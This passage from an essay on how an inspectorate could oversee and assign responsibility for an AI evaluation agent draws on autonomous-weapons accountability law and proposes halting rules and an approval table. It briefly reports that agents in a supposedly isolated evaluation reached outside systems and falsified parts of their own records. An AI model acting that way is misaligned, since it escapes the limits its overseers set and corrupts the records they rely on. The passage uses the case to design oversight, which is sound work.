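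- Gradual widening: each extension looks too small to refuse. Ten extensions of 10% each turn 72 hours into about 187. Armies have loosened limits on weapons in a similar way. The person who approves an extension should therefore compare the new limit with the original one, as well as with the last.
- No enforcement by the environment: the mandate forbids something that the room still allows. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an evaluation that should have isolated them reached outside systems and falsified parts of some of their own records, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Engineers should test the barriers before the agent starts, and again after any change to the room.
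- Approval as a formality: someone signs the mandate without having understood it. Records can prove that a person approved something, but Zhao points out that they cannot show what the person understood. Before the run, a colleague could ask the signer to explain what the agent would be able to do if one of the limits failed.

The inspectorate can also test its own checks. Zhao suggests planting known violations in a set of records, deleting some of the evidence, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict. Zhao has not yet run this test, and an inspectorate should run it before relying on the method, because auditors who miss most of the planted violations have little reason to trust a finding that there were none.

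### Who answers for an autonomous weapon

When a limit on an autonomous weapon fails and people die, investigators have to connect the harm to someone's decision. A SIPRI report by Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examines how they could do this under the laws that make individuals criminally responsible for war crimes and states responsible for breaking their international obligations.

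Suppose a weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The engineers may have written a target profile that buses also fit, but they are hard to prosecute, partly because several teams may have worked on the software, perhaps years before the war. The International Criminal Court's treaty also requires anyone who helps with a crime to do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and careless engineers have no such purpose.

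The commander who authorised the weapon is easier to identify. Commanders can be guilty if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to stop them. Some lawyers think a commander who skips a software update that would have made the weapon more accurate could be negligent. But the doctrine of command responsibility was developed for human subordinates. A weapon cannot intend a crime, so if the operator did not commit one either, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for.

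The operator who activated the weapon is criminally responsible if they meant it to hit civilians, but not if they could not have foreseen the strike. Lawyers disagree about the cases in between, such as when an operator knew that buses used the road and took the risk.

State responsibility fills part of this gap, because it doesn't depend on finding one guilty person and it covers omissions as well as actions. For example, a state may be responsible for failing to review the weapon properly before using it. Governments disagree about accidents. The United States holds that unintended harm from a malfunction does not in itself violate IHL, while Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful harm that their autonomous weapons cause, including through malfunctions.

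Bo and colleagues recommend that states establish in advance who has to decide what, when and where. Investigators could then ask what each person knew or should have foreseen at each decision point. Digital logs can help, but if a weapon uses machine learning, they may still not show why it chose its target. Bo and colleagues conclude that states should not use a weapon whose features prevent an effective investigation. Likewise, an inspectorate should not use an evaluation agent if it could not reconstruct the agent's run.

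### Who answers within an inspectorate

War crimes law does not apply to a software test, but the method of tracing responsibility through decision points carries over. An inspectorate could assign responsibility for each decision as follows:

| Decision | Who answers for it | What an investigator would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the agent | The head of testing | Had anyone measured its error rates on similar tests? |
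| Signing the mandate | The chief inspector | Could a careful inspector have foreseen the gap? |
| Certifying the test room | A named engineer | Did the barriers work when the agent started? |
| Halting the agent | The inspector on duty | Did the agent meet a condition for halting, and how quickly did the inspector act? |
| Issuing the finding | The head of the inspectorate | Did the evidence support it, and what did the second team conclude? |

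The inspector on duty should be able to halt the agent without asking a superior. The inspectorate should not punish inspectors for false alarms, because a mistaken halt usually causes only a delay, while halting too late may let the company's secrets leak. The company's representative may also pause the agent but should have to give a reason, which goes into the record.

The chief inspector should not issue the finding alone, because a gap in the mandate could be why the agent found nothing. The IAEA also separates these roles. Its inspectors report what they saw, other staff evaluate it together with everything else the agency knows about the state, and the director general presents the conclusions to the governing board. If an inspectorate wrongly cleared a dangerous model, its head could not then blame the agent or the most junior person present.

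### Does advance approval leave nobody responsible?

Critics of advance approval can argue that it spreads responsibility until nobody holds it. If the agent leaks a secret on the third day, the chief inspector can say that the engineers certified the room. The engineers can say that they built what the mandate required, and the developer can say that nobody was supposed to use the agent that way. Bo and colleagues describe the same danger with weapons, where one person's early mistake can make it hard for the commander, or the whole chain of command, to act as the law requires, and investigators may struggle to find where the failure lies. With step approval, the record shows who approved the action that caused the leak.

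The record of approvals is less useful than it appears, because each expert is responsible only for the steps they approved and nobody is responsible for the combined result. Suppose ten experts share 20,000 approvals. One lets the agent open a confidential file, and another approves a report that quotes it. Both can truthfully say that the step they approved looked harmless.

The chief inspector who signs a mandate approves the whole arrangement, including the possibility that the agent will combine a file with a report. An investigator can compare one document with the ledger and question one person, who had two hours to consider the decision instead of two minutes. One named approver is easier to hold to account than many people who clicked "approve". Zhao similarly argues that auditors can still check a single approval for a defined batch of actions, while asking people to approve each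 action may encourage them to trust the machine too much.

However, having the chief inspector sign the mandate makes it easy to find someone to blame, whether or not they deserve it. After a Patriot battery shot down an American F-18 in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for an officer who had acted as the Army trained him to. It is fair to hold the chief inspector responsible only if they had enough time and information to judge the mandate, and the authority to refuse it. If governments have already announced the date of the inspection and nobody may postpone it, the signature is a formality, and whoever set the date is responsible.

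Even a careful inspector could not have foreseen some failures. Punishing an individual for these would be unfair, but the company has still lost its secrets, so the inspectorate itself should answer for the damage, much as Switzerland expects states to answer for their weapons. The agreement should settle in advance who pays compensation, because member states are unlikely to agree on it after a leak.
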